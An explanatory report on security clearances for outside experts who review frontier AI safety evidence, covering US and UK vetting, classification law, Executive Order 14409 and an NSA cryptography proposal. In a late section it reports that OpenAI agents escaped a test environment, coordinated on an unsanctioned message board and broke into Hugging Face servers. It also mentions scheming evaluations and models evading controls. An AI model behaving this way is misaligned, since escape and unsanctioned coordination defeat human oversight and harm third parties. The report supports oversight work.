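# Security clearances for outside experts who review frontier AI safety evidence

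## What a security clearance is and what outside AI reviewers ask to see

A security clearance is a government's decision that it can trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. Classified information is information a government has formally marked as secret under a law or an executive order. Governments developed clearances mainly for soldiers, officials and defence contractors, and most people who hold one still work for a government or one of its contractors.

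One proposal in artificial intelligence (AI) policy would extend clearances to outside experts who check whether the most capable AI models are safe. The companies that build these "frontier" models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hold evidence about the models' dangers that they will not publish, some of which draws on government secrets. Outsiders who cannot see the evidence have to take the companies' word for it, but showing it to them risks a leak. Supporters hope clearances will make that risk small enough to accept.

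### How clearances work

A clearance alone does not entitle its holder to read classified information. The holder must also have a need to know, meaning that their task requires the particular information. For example, an analyst with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines has no claim to files on biological weapons. Under US rules, the task must perform or assist a lawful government function, and whoever has the information decides whether the person needs it. This is a hurdle for a nonprofit that reviews AI companies on the public's behalf, because some part of the government has to accept that the review assists its own work.

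Individuals cannot apply for a clearance themselves. A government agency or a contractor that already has clearance must sponsor them, and Britain has the same rule. An AI researcher therefore cannot get cleared first and look for reviewing work afterwards. Once a sponsor makes the request, investigators look into the person's background, and officials then decide whether to grant the clearance, a step called adjudication.

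The three main US levels follow the damage that a disclosure could do to national security.

| Country | Level | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US | Confidential | Information whose disclosure could cause damage |
| US | Secret | Information whose disclosure could cause serious damage |
| US | Top Secret | Information whose disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage |
| US | Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) | Intelligence sources and methods, in separate compartments |
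| US Energy Department | L | Nuclear weapons data up to Confidential; other classified information up to Secret |
| US Energy Department | Q | Nuclear weapons data and other classified information up to Top Secret |
| UK | Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Identity, right to work, job history and criminal record check for ordinary government work |
| UK | Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | Work close to people, sites or material that terrorists might target or use |
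| UK | Security Check (SC) | Regular access to Secret material, occasional supervised access to Top Secret |
| UK | Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular unsupervised access to Top Secret material |

Access to SCI requires a separate approval in addition to a clearance, usually Top Secret, and a person may have access to one compartment but not another. The Energy Department has its own two levels because a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act, governs nuclear weapons data. On the British list, BPSS is a pre-employment check, not a clearance, and CTC concerns physical closeness to likely targets more than access to secret files. A person who regularly reads secret documents needs SC or DV.

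### Who the outside reviewers are

An outside reviewer is a person who examines a developer's safety evidence but does not work for that developer. Small specialist organisations do much of this work. METR, a nonprofit, measures models' ability to carry out substantial tasks on their own, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The company Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. Academics and large contractors, such as the consulting firm Accenture, also take part. For the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of capabilities and behaviours including long-running autonomous work, deception, planning laboratory experiments and offensive hacking.

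Government institutes are outside reviewers too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISSI, a US Commerce Department unit called CAISI until autumn 2026, test models under voluntary agreements like those described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

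Until recently, most reviewers saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too little, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before public release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs, and testing the model alone cannot reveal this.

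In September 2026 the leaders of several developers accepted much of this argument and promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such evaluators start by examining how a company monitors its AI agents, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and whether the models are aligned with their developers' intentions. Developers have kept the promise unevenly. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this kind of access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI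 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he praised the choice of partners.

### The evidence, from least to most dangerous if leaked

Published summaries do no harm, since anyone can already read them, but they are weak evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public documents rarely let a reader work out the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

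Internal reports come next. Brundage and colleagues list risk assessments, decision logs, board minutes, records of how the company used its computing power, and interviews and even casual conversations with staff. Most of this would embarrass the company or help its competitors if it leaked. Training methods are more sensitive. Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as carrying a high risk of what they call capability reconstruction, in which a rival learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.

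Incident logs record failures, such as a model evading a control or a user getting past a filter. They can embarrass a company as much as any board minutes, but an attacker could also use them to find a weakness the company has not yet fixed.

Dangerous-capability results show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can share these results in very different amounts of detail. The least detailed form is a bare assurance, such as OpenAI's statement to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The most detailed is a complete set of transcripts, which lets a reviewer catch a badly designed test but may contain hazardous details about particular pathogens. Brundage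 and colleagues add that in biosecurity, even the test questions and the answer key may be unfit to publish.

Safeguard details include the thresholds at which filters block a request, the data used to train the model to refuse requests, and collections of prompts that have got past the defences. Reviewers need these details to test whether the defences withstand attack, but an attacker could use them in the same way. Reviewers also ask for "helpful-only" versions of a model, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use such a version for a cyberattack.

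Model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, are the most sensitive material. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's controls, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Hurel and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA, which the company distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. They class the episode as accidental exposure and attribute it to human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

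Few reviews need a copy of the weights, however. A company can let reviewers inspect a model's inner workings through a controlled interface while the weights stay on its own servers. Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels that combine depth of access to the model with the amount of information about it:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. The reviewer puts questions to the model and reads its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning.
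- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. The reviewer can also see the probabilities behind each word of an answer and can retrain the model on custom data.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, including the model's internal states and full internal test reports.

They found no case, as of January 2026, of outside evaluators piloting white-box methods on a closed commercial model. They also read the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as calling for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

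These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They based them on three workshops and consultations, with 39 experts in all and funding from Google. Some of the threats they list are hypothetical, and many of their real examples do not involve evaluators. They also found that every type of access carries some risk, because even a user who can only question a model can collect enough answers to train an imitation.

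### How developers vet reviewers today

Little is public about how developers check outside reviewers. Brundage and colleagues describe individually negotiated, strictly confidential contracts that sometimes keep even the evaluator's identity secret. Hurel and colleagues found that developers decide on access ad hoc and have inconsistent security expectations. Neither Hurel and colleagues nor Charnock and colleagues surveyed developers' personnel checks, so these studies don't show how many reviewers have had a background check or how thorough it was. In one public arrangement, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks in 2026 stress-testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, with no known requirement that either hold a security clearance.

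OpenAI runs its own vetting scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in which it checks security researchers' identity and trustworthiness before giving them more permissive models. Hurel and colleagues mention the scheme as a precedent but note that it covers only cybersecurity.

The three studies' recommendations for developers overlap a good deal. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators share responsibility for security screening of personnel to guard against model theft. They also recommend that developers approve access on a need-to-know basis, an idea borrowed from government practice. To guard against the use of a model as a weapon, they suggest vetting third parties and granting access in tiers "depending on clearance or scope of evaluation". The word "clearance" appears in a table without explanation, so it could mean a government's decision or merely a developer's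 own grade of trust.

Charnock and colleagues give personnel screening a smaller role. They list it among the physical safeguards for reviewers who come on site, along with escorts and supervised reading rooms. Other industries routinely use all of these. They think evaluators are unlikely to leak information, and that developers could offer AL2 access now with controlled interfaces and nondisclosure agreements. On that view, most reviews could go ahead without government clearances.

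Brundage and colleagues come closest to calling for security clearances. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can support. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2 they gather direct evidence over months, and at AAL-3 they have full access and monitor the company for years. An AAL-4 audit has to hold up even if a powerful organisation is trying to cheat, as might happen when checking an agreement between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues expect that governments will probably have to take part at this level, partly to give auditors access to national security information, and that auditors may need clearances.

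But Brundage and colleagues say AAL-4 is not yet feasible. For now, they recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 for the leading companies. To make the higher levels possible, they suggest rigorous background checks before auditors see the most sensitive information, and dividing that information among several auditors so that none holds all of it. They concede that such intensive vetting will probably be hard to scale.

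### The case for clearances

If reviewers need serious background checks, governments already know how to do them. An AI company can call references and search public records, but a government can also search police, immigration and intelligence files that private employers may not open. It also has trained investigators and written standards for deciding whom to clear. One clearance could in principle serve several developers, whereas today a group such as METR has to satisfy Anthropic and OpenAI separately. Smaller developers would gain the most because they have little or no security staff.

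Clearances also bring reviewers into a system backed by criminal penalties. When a reviewer breaks a nondisclosure agreement, the company's usual remedy is a lawsuit, and a small nonprofit could never pay damages equal to the value of a stolen frontier model. In the United States, unlawful disclosure of national defence information can bring up to ten years in prison per count, and the law covers gross negligence as well as intent. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 allows up to two years for officials and government contractors, and the National Security Act 2023 allows a life sentence in cases that involve a foreign power. These penalties depend on the information disclosed, not on the reviewer's clearance, so they would protect safety evidence only where a government can lawfully classify it.

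A security clearance can give reviewers access to what governments know about threats, which private vetting cannot. Whether a model's help with a cyberattack matters depends on what attackers can already do without it, and intelligence agencies hold much of the best information on that. For nuclear weapons, the facts needed to check a model's answers may themselves be secret. Under Executive Order 14409, US officials decide whether a model exceeds a classified threshold of cyber capability, so a reviewer without a clearance could test the model for months and still not know whether it does.

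## Which AI safety material can legally be classified

A clearance controls access only to classified information, so its value to an outside reviewer depends on how much safety evidence a government can lawfully classify. In the United States, officials can classify only information that the government owns, makes, commissions or controls, which limits their reach because most safety evidence belongs to private companies. AI material can still become secret in several ways, and in 2026 the government added one and considered another.

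### The test in Executive Order 13526

The basic US rules are in the Obama administration's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), usually known as Executive Order 13526. An official may classify a piece of information only if all of these conditions hold:

- The official has "original classification authority", which belongs to the president, the vice president, designated agency heads and officials to whom they have delegated it in writing.
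- The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The information falls into one of eight categories.
- The official determines that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The categories of information that can be classified would exclude little AI evidence. They include cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems and infrastructure that bear on national security, and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". A report that a model can help build a nerve agent or break into a power grid fits easily, and an official could readily describe the damage a leak would cause.

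The ownership condition is the main obstacle. If a developer's staff write a report for their managers on the risks of the company's newest model, and the government has no part in it, no official can classify the report, however alarming it is. The company cannot classify it either, because it has no classification authority. A "Secret" label added by an employee has no force under the order. Trade secret law and confidentiality contracts protect the report instead.

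The report's legal status becomes less clear once the company gives it to an agency, because an official might then argue that the agency's copy is under government control. That argument is much weaker for the company's original, which the company wrote without any government role and still holds. An official's memo assessing the report, however, is a government product, and the government can classify it even if the report itself stays unclassified.

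The order also forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law, spare an organisation embarrassment or restrain competition. They may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, and if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must leave the information unclassified. A developer therefore could not properly ask a friendly agency to classify an evaluation because it was embarrassing. But the first three prohibitions depend on the official's motive, which is hard to prove when there is also a real security reason.

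If an official cannot set an earlier date for declassification, classification lasts ten years by default and can run to 25. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is less than ten years old, so even the default period is a long time in AI.

### How AI material becomes secret

#### Evaluations built on classified data

AI safety material probably most often becomes classified because it uses information that is already classified. In this process, called derivative classification, anyone who summarises or extracts classified information must carry its markings over to the new document, and needs no classification authority to do so. If a test of a model's biological knowledge draws its questions from a classified intelligence report on a foreign weapons programme, those questions are classified as soon as they are written. Any part of the answer key or the results that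 would reveal what was in the report is classified too.

The best-known AI example concerns nuclear weapons. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that manages the US nuclear arsenal. NNSA specialists questioned Claude in a secure environment to find out whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic's own staff lacked the classified knowledge needed to judge the answers.

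The NNSA then used the secret findings to draw up a list it could share with Anthropic's technical staff. The list described signs that a conversation might concern weapons development instead of, say, nuclear medicine or a physics course. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. The company reported in August 2025 that in a test on several hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught about 95% of the worrying ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

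An outside reviewer without a clearance could repeat that test and check the arithmetic. The reviewer would need a clearance to check whether the NNSA had chosen the right warning signs, or what its specialists had found when they questioned the model.

#### Restricted Data

Nuclear weapons information is also subject to a stricter law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is classified as soon as it exists, without an official having to decide to classify it. The definition applies no matter who owns the information.

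The Energy Department has applied the law to private work. In 2001 it classified parts of a laser process for enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex Systems had developed. The government's power to stop someone from publishing is less certain. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which the journalist Howard Morland had written without access to secret files. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on whether the born-secret principle is constitutional.

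A model under review might itself produce Restricted Data. If it combined public facts into a workable nuclear weapon design during a test, the transcript on the reviewer's laptop could be Restricted Data, even though neither the reviewer nor the company had ever seen classified information. No court has considered such a case. A careful reviewer would agree with the Energy Department beforehand on how to handle such a transcript, or leave nuclear testing to people with Q clearances.

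No equivalent rule covers biological information. A model's instructions for making a pathogen more contagious might be just as dangerous, but they do not become secret automatically.

#### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency concludes that publication would harm national security. It can do this even when the government has no property interest in the invention. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it repeatedly, and anyone who violates one can face up to two years in prison. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

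In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order under this law after applying for a patent on an encryption device. The university protested, and the government withdrew the order within months.

The law matters less for safety evidence, because the usual trigger is a patent application and people rarely try to patent risk assessments or incident logs. It could apply to a new safeguard, training method or code-breaking technique. Even then, a clearance alone would not let a reviewer see the invention. The secrecy order binds the inventor, who needs the government's permission to show the invention to anyone not already covered by the order.

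#### Government contracts

A company that works for the government can also produce classified information, because work done for the government meets the ownership condition. The contract normally specifies which parts of the work are classified. If a contractor or grant recipient unexpectedly produces information that seems to need classification, it must protect the information and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

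A developer may therefore hold both classified and unclassified safety evidence about closely related models. In 2025 Anthropic introduced versions of Claude for US national security customers. An outside reviewer needs no clearance to examine tests of the public version, but tests of how a government version behaves when given classified documents on a classified network are likely to be classified.

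### Executive Order 14409 and its secret benchmark

In 2026 the government also made part of the evaluation of ordinary commercial models secret. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for working with developers.

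The benchmarking process assesses AI models' cyber capabilities and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, jointly develop the process. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department has a unit that tests frontier models, but it has only a consulting role in this process. Agencies are to share the assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which allows them to include outside reviewers but doesn't require it. A reviewer would normally need a clearance to receive an assessment that was still classified.

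Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. The 30-day limit applies to the period before partners get the model, so public release may come later. The stated aims of the partners' early access are to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure; they do not include outside safety review. By its own terms, the section does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

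Breaking Defense (2026) reported that most of the system is voluntary, but a developer cannot opt out of being assessed by the NSA and may not be told the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained, "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." The order does not compel a company to hand over an unreleased model, but the NSA can test any model on public sale.

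### The framework that was not classified but stayed secret

The agencies finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August, but the White House declined to publish it, even though the framework, unlike the benchmark and the threshold, was unclassified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the government would not "broadcast" material to the world merely because it was unclassified. The order did not require publication, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details. It was unclear who the trusted partners would be, or whether they could include foreign governments.

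A reviewer with a Top Secret clearance had no better claim to see the unclassified framework than a reviewer without one, because the government was choosing at its own discretion whom to show it to.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works on democratic institutions, asked four agencies for the framework's text on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act. On September 1 it sued them in the federal court in Washington. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) describes "a secret de facto regulatory regime" and asks for the text, the names of the participants, the terms on which they take part, the criteria for granting access to models and the legal authority for the programme. It expressly does not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reported that the group wanted a ruling by the end of September because new models were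 going through the process every few weeks.

Leaving out the classified material was sensible. Agencies can withhold properly classified records, and courts usually defer to them. To withhold an unclassified framework, they need another exemption, such as the one for confidential business information. Executive Order 13526 also allows an agency to classify a record after someone has requested it. The record must meet the usual test for classification, and the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official must take part in or direct the decision on each document.

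Besides the lawsuit, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had signed a letter urging the White House to release the framework, Semafor reported. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### One agency as author and judge

Critics of the order object to its secrecy and to the NSA's double role. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes that the NSA helps develop a classified standard and its director then makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini contrasts the NSA with a civilian agency such as the Commerce Department, and expects the process to run as a classified intelligence function, without regulators' usual public rulemaking. The Federation of American Scientists'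 *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, argues that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on trust in institutions.

The order is less clear than the critics suggest about who decides which models are covered. Officials are to "determine the threshold" for covered models, and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Read strictly, this lets the director set the threshold but leaves open who applies it to a particular model. Tech Policy Press and Wilson Sonsini both read it as giving the director power over individual models, which is also the most practical reading. If they are right, the NSA has a large part in both setting the threshold and applying it, while other agencies that might disagree have only a right to be consulted.

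This arrangement has a practical defence. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. But even an expert agency's benchmark needs an outside check, because an error, such as a test that a model can pass by memorising the answers, could otherwise go unnoticed. Cleared outside reviewers could provide that check if the NSA agreed that they had a need to know.

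VandeHei also reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. It is not entirely clear why officials keep this heavier regulation quiet. Such rejections seem inconsistent with a purely voluntary framework. VandeHei does not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether these were formal decisions or informal requests that companies chose to follow.

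### The NSA's proposal on cryptography

The NSA's most far-reaching idea is to require clearances for research. In early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) states that they had consulted the government on what to disclose and when.

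On December 6, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much tighter control of AI-powered cryptography work, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. The story, which ran in Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), described three possible rules. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see significant code-breaking findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption. The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request.

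Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant these as formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. Two days later, the NSA did not say whether it had asked the companies for a pause, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The proposal fits poorly with ordinary classification law. If a company finds a method for breaking common encryption with its own staff, model and computers, officials cannot classify it, because the company did not produce it for the government. This is true even though cryptology is on the list of categories and a leak would plainly damage national security. Officials would need some other legal authority over the company. A contract to do the research for the NSA would provide it, and export controls or a new statute might. A secrecy order would bind the company if it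 applied for a patent, but a company hoping to keep the method secret would have no reason to apply.

An initial review by the NSA would not make the company's discovery classified, though the NSA could classify its own analysis of what it was shown. If the company then accepted that analysis and used it in further work, the results could become derivatively classified. Over time, the company might find it difficult to separate its own mathematics from the government's.

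The NSA's idea would also require a clearance to look for something that nobody knows yet, whereas people normally need one to read an existing secret. Reuters noted that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and that the rule would be the strictest US limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the spread of strong encryption. One of its sources said that some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

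Opinion on the proposal is divided. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make the decisions about code-breaking research. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian thought the effort would fail because foreign companies would continue the research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that some industry heavyweights and independent experts believed controls would harm national security. Soghoian's point is strong where foreign models are only months behind, but weaker if the government needs only a short delay, for instance to give banks and hospitals time to replace vulnerable encryption.

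### Five documents

The table sorts five documents by what a clearance would do for an outside reviewer who wanted to read them. "Vetting signal" means the law does not require a clearance, but a company might reasonably ask for one as evidence that the reviewer is trustworthy.

| Document | Role of a clearance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internal risk report | Irrelevant | The company wrote it for its own use, and a leak would mainly embarrass the company or help competitors |
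| Biology test using classified data | Legally required | The questions and answers carry the classification of their source |
| Model weights | Vetting signal | The company owns them, but a thief could misuse them badly |
| Incident log | Vetting signal | The company owns it, but it may reveal weaknesses that nobody has fixed |
| NSA benchmark score | Legally required | The government produced it through a classified process |

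The line between "irrelevant" and "vetting signal" is a judgement about risk, and a cautious company might draw it elsewhere. The company has no such choice when the law requires a clearance. An agency head can show classified information to someone without a clearance in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to life, but a routine safety review would not qualify.

Small changes in the facts can move a document to another row. If the risk report quotes a classified briefing on foreign hackers, the quoted part is classified. That part should go in a separate annex where practicable, so that reviewers without clearances can read the rest. If the company builds its biology test from published papers, reviewers need no clearance, even if the model's answers are more dangerous than anything in the classified version. The NSA could declassify a benchmark score, or release only the fact that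 a model had fallen below the threshold.

Model weights are the clearest example of material that the government cannot classify merely because it is dangerous. The government has used other powers instead. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive based on export-control law, and within ninety minutes the company suspended worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, nobody had used that authority to control access to an AI model before. *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models*, in The Times of Israel, reported that the directive barred all foreign nationals from the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Until the department lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic could not lawfully let reviewers who were foreign nationals use the models, although nothing about the models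 was classified.

### Access and publication

A security clearance gives an outside reviewer no right to see company material. Executive Order 13526 requires anyone who reads classified information to have a clearance, a need to know, and a signed nondisclosure agreement, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a private company's files. If a reviewer asks Google for an incident log, Google can refuse whether or not the reviewer has a Top Secret clearance.

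Access to that material has to come from an agreement or a law that compels disclosure. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. An auditor hired this way could read risk reports, logs and unclassified test results under an ordinary contract, and would need a clearance only to see material the government had classified.

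A reviewer also cannot publish classified findings without the government's approval. The nondisclosure agreement imposes this duty, which continues after the review ends. It covers the reviewer's own conclusions if they reveal what the classified sources contained. It also applies after a leak, because information stays classified even after an unauthorized disclosure. A reviewer who discovered that the NSA's benchmark badly underrated a model could tell the NSA, and perhaps other cleared officials with a need to know, but could not warn the public in any detail.

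Someone with authorised access can challenge a classification they believe is improper. The agency must arrange an impartial review and protect the challenger from retaliation. The challenger can then appeal to a panel of senior officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives and other government bodies. An agency head who loses can appeal to the president, and the information stays classified in the meantime. The procedure does not cover documents that a nondisclosure agreement requires a person to submit for review before publication, which is how a reviewer's draft report would usually reach the government.

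Unclassified reviews can move much faster. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and they published their analysis on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Their analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts, described how roughly 1,200 AI agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and some 700 joined the attack. If the transcripts had been classified, METR and Redwood would have needed the government's permission to publish any of this.

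## How a person gets cleared and how long it takes

A reviewer who needs to read classified safety evidence must first be vetted, through a system that involves more than 100 US agencies. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) reports that the agency also makes 85% of clearance decisions. For a contractor's employee who needs a Top Secret clearance, the whole process now takes about eight months on average.

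### Sponsorship, questionnaire and investigation

The sponsor starts the case by certifying that the person's work requires classified information at a particular level. This step can stop outside reviewers, because an academic or a small nonprofit with no government contract has nobody to make the request. The official statistics leave out the time spent finding a sponsor, since they count from when the sponsor begins to collect the applicant's information.

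The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86. It covers ten years of homes and jobs, as well as relatives, debts, arrests, drug use, foreign travel and close foreign contacts. Applicants must also list conferences they attended outside the United States in the past seven years, which may be a long list for a machine learning researcher. A deliberately false answer is a crime and often harms the applicant more than the truth would have.

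Officials at five agencies told GAO that people typically need three to ten days to complete the form, and another two to five to correct any mistakes. Some cases come back for other reasons, such as missing fingerprints or a request for the wrong level of investigation. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the interagency body in charge of reforming the system, gives a rejection rate of 2.9% for April to June 2026. Rejected cases took an average of 12.5 days to resolve. DCSA has begun introducing a simpler questionnaire, but it had collected only a few hundred by the end of June.

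The background investigation comes next. For a Secret clearance, investigators rely mostly on records, including criminal, credit and FBI files, and interview the applicant only if something needs explaining. For Top Secret, they always interview the applicant and also talk to people such as colleagues, neighbours and former spouses. Both levels normally require US citizenship.

Foreign connections add work even for citizens. DCSA's (2025) price list for fiscal year 2027 includes a $990 charge for cases that need inquiries abroad. For applicants from the Defense Department, DCSA automatically runs an extra screening if it finds a foreign connection. A researcher who did a doctorate in Zurich and writes papers with colleagues in Beijing will probably be asked about both.

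### The 13 guidelines

After the investigation, an adjudicator decides whether to grant the clearance. The adjudicator follows Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2016 for the whole government. The directive lists 13 subjects that can raise doubts about a person.

| Guideline | Example of a concern |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for a violent attempt to overthrow the government |
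| B. Foreign influence | Close relatives or large investments abroad |
| C. Foreign preference | A post in a foreign government |
| D. Sexual behaviour | Conduct that exposes the person to blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | False answers on the questionnaire |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts or unexplained wealth |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drunk driving |
| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Recent use of illegal drugs |
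| I. Psychological conditions | An untreated condition that impairs judgement |
| J. Criminal conduct | A pattern of offences, even minor ones |
| K. Handling protected information | Leaking confidential documents |
| L. Outside activities | Work for a foreign organisation |
| M. Use of information technology | Breaking into a computer system |

None of these automatically disqualifies a person. The adjudicator considers the person's whole life, including how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened and whether it is likely to happen again. But the directive requires adjudicators to resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security, so an applicant with an ambiguous record can be denied a clearance.

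Some of the guidelines pose particular problems for AI reviewers. Guideline K covers companies' proprietary information as well as government secrets, so a former employee who leaked a developer's internal safety documents could have trouble, even if many people thought the leak was justified. Guideline M could count against a security researcher who once tested a system without its owner's permission. Guideline L extends to paid or volunteer work for any organisation, foreign or American, that analyses or publishes material on defence, intelligence, foreign affairs or protected technology, which includes many think tanks that work on AI. An adjudicator has to look into such work, but can dismiss the concern if it does not conflict with the person's security duties.

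When the government intends to refuse an applicant, it normally gives its reasons in writing, and the applicant can contest them. Contesting them can add many months, so it is of little use to someone who wanted to examine a particular model.

### Interim clearances, briefings and continuous vetting

DCSA routinely considers contractors' employees for an interim clearance, which lets them start before the full investigation is finished. The decision relies on a clean questionnaire, a fingerprint check and a few quick record searches. Applicants with complicated foreign ties are less likely to get an interim clearance. Applicants cannot appeal if DCSA declines to grant one, and the agency can withdraw it if investigators later find something worrying.

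An interim clearance may not cover the material that an AI reviewer needs. An interim Secret clearance does not give access to Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, and an interim Top Secret clearance does not normally give access to intelligence compartments. Some intelligence agencies, including the NSA, also usually require a polygraph.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of workers going through vetting can start their jobs after a preliminary decision, though permission to start does not by itself allow them to read classified information. In April to June 2026, the preliminary decision took an average of 24 days at the level that includes Top Secret and 11 days at the level that includes Secret. However, only about half of agencies had recently supplied data, and many of the workers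 counted were not seeking clearances.

Once cleared, the person must sign a nondisclosure agreement and attend a security briefing before seeing anything classified. Access to intelligence compartments requires a second agreement and separate briefings. These steps are short, but the nondisclosure agreement's limits on publication may deter some academics.

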